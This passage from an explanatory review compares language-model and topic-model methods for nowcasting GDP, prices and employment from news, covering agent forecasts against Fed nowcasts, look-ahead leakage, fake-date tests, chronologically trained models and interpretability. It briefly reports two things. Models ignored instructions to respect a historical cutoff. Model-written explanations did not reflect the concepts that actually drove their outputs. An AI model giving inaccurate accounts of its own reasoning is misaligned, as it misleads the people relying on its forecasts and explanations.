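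The models did better than the consensus on production and housing, and worse on consumer spending and prices. Consumer prices, retail sales and the Fed's preferred price index account for 87% of the average model's shortfall against the consensus. Zhao and colleagues compared the models with the regional Federal Reserve banks by the returns their forecasts would have earned from hypothetical hourly bets in prediction markets. Three of the four models beat the Atlanta Fed on GDP, but none beat the New York Fed. The Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four models on consumer prices.

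Hourly nowcasts make the evidence look larger than it is, because many of them predict the same release. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on first-quarter GDP, for example, but the outcomes all depended on one official figure. The main evaluation covers fewer than a hundred releases.

In July and August 2026, the same researchers compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with a team of agents that included an independent verifier. The single agent scored −0.080 and the team scored +0.020. The team stayed closer to the consensus and correctly predicted the direction of the surprise in 54% of releases, compared with 38% for the single agent. The test covered 16 indicators over two months, so that gap is only about five releases.

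This is good evidence that language models can produce competitive nowcasts, and newer models may do better. It provides little evidence about news as a predictor, because the agents could also search for official statistics, survey results and market commentary. Three tests showed no sign that the agents simply copied the consensus or the Fed's nowcasts, but the evaluation did not test agents restricted to newspapers or agents without access to them.

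### When the training text contains the answer

A language model can make a forecasting test less reliable than a topic model fitted to the whole archive would, because the language model's training text may include the outcome, a problem called leakage. For example, a model asked in 2026 to forecast US unemployment from the news of March 2020 may have been trained on thousands of articles about the following month.

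*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models reproduced past economic and financial figures almost exactly. Telling the models to respect a historical cutoff did not prevent this, and neither did masking, which removes identifying details such as dates and names from the text. Masking is particularly difficult for macroeconomic news because the figures can reveal the date. For example, an article reporting that US unemployment has jumped to 14.7% identifies April 2020.

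Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a simple check on such instructions:

1. Tell the model that today is 15 May 2005, supply current growth, inflation and interest rates, and forbid it to use any other knowledge from after May 2002.
2. Ask repeatedly for the interest rate a year ahead.
3. Repeat the request with the same figures and cutoff, but move today's date far beyond the model's release.
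4. Compare the two sets of forecasts.

If the model obeyed the instruction, the date should make no difference, but it did for every model tested. The check shows that a test on past data is suspect, but it doesn't measure how much the leakage improves the model's apparent accuracy.

Eliseev and Seleznev also describe context bias. Even if a model's forecast of a past event does not use the memorized outcome, it may use other training data about the period, such as policy debates and medical reports, that the prompt leaves out. The model will not have this background when it forecasts the future, so its accuracy on past events is a poor guide to its future accuracy.

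The safest remedy is to test only on periods after the model's release, as Zhao and colleagues did. Bybee used articles published after GPT-3.5's training ended in September 2021, and the agreement with surveys persisted. The correlation with revisions in professional forecasts was 0.61, but it came from only 13 series over five quarters. To learn how a model performs in recessions, a forecaster would have to wait for several to occur, and the model would be obsolete by then.

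Another remedy is to train models only on text available at the time. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach with ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that can follow a prompt, including one trained only on text from 1999 or earlier, which leaves more than two decades for testing. *NoLBERT* (2025) trains a model only on text from 1976 to 1995, which also keeps it from mixing up the meanings a phrase had in different eras. The twelve models in *DatedGPT* (2026) have yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, so researchers can process each article with a model trained only on earlier text.

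These models prevent leakage but are much weaker than current ones. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 9 billion for the small model that Chen and colleagues used. If a dated model forecasts poorly, the cause could be its small size rather than a lack of useful information in the news. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* therefore presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

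Evidence on the size of the look-ahead bias comes from stock returns and is mixed. The ChronoBERT study found the bias modest when predicting returns from news. In the DatedGPT study, models whose training text covered the outcome period showed an extra 0.26 percentage points of apparent return for each standard deviation of their signal, a clearly significant effect. The bias could be worse for GDP or inflation, because there are few figures and newspapers report them repeatedly, whereas few people write about one firm's return on one day.

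Encoders that only classify tone are less exposed to leakage because they don't generate figures. Ayivodji and colleagues also scored their articles with six generative models but excluded those scores from the forecasts because of leakage. They consider FinBERT largely safe, but the text used to train the underlying BERT model runs to October 2018, after about three quarters of their test period. FinBERT is unlikely to recall Canadian GDP, though it may have learned from later events which words are bad news, much as a full-sample topic model learns from later articles.

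### Cost, reproducibility and interpretation

A topic model processes an archive once and measures attention to every topic. Bybee's design needs a new pass through the articles for each variable, and the 14 variables required about 1.85 million answers. Because OpenAI charged for each request, Bybee sampled 300 articles a month, which left out most of the *Journal*'s coverage. Smaller models that researchers can run themselves reduce this cost, but LDA is still cheaper.

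Both methods can give different results on repeated runs. LDA depends on its random starting point, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that a language model's answers can vary even at the setting that should remove randomness. Researchers can save estimated topics, or a language model with public weights, and use them again years later. They can't do this with a model that a company runs on its own servers and may change or withdraw. The choice of language model seems to matter moderately. Sentence scores from many pairs of the six generative models that Ayivodji and colleagues tried had correlations above 0.7, and averaging the scores over a month should make the resulting series more similar.

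A language model's forecast is harder to explain than one based on topic shares. Bybee asked GPT-3.5 for a short explanation with each answer and treated these explanations as a guide to its reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared such explanations with the concepts that influenced the output inside Gemma-2-9B, and found the explanations unreliable. With topic shares, a forecaster can trace a forecast to particular topics and then to the articles behind them.

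Predictors from language models may be getting easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that separates a model's internal numbers into features that each respond to one concept. They kept 7,278 features related to economics and sorted them into 46 topics, such as inflation, unemployment and fiscal deficits. When they used these labelled features to predict stock returns, the resulting trading strategy had a ratio of average return to volatility of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for a strategy based on ordinary embeddings from the same model. Such features could give macroeconomic forecasters named series much like topic shares, but nobody appears to have tested them on GDP, consumption or employment.

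Language models can also name the topics in a topic model without supplying any predictors. Ayivodji and colleagues used one to name their 20 LDA topics, based on the leading words and a sample of articles. The names do not enter the regressions, so naming the topics this way causes no leakage in the forecasts.
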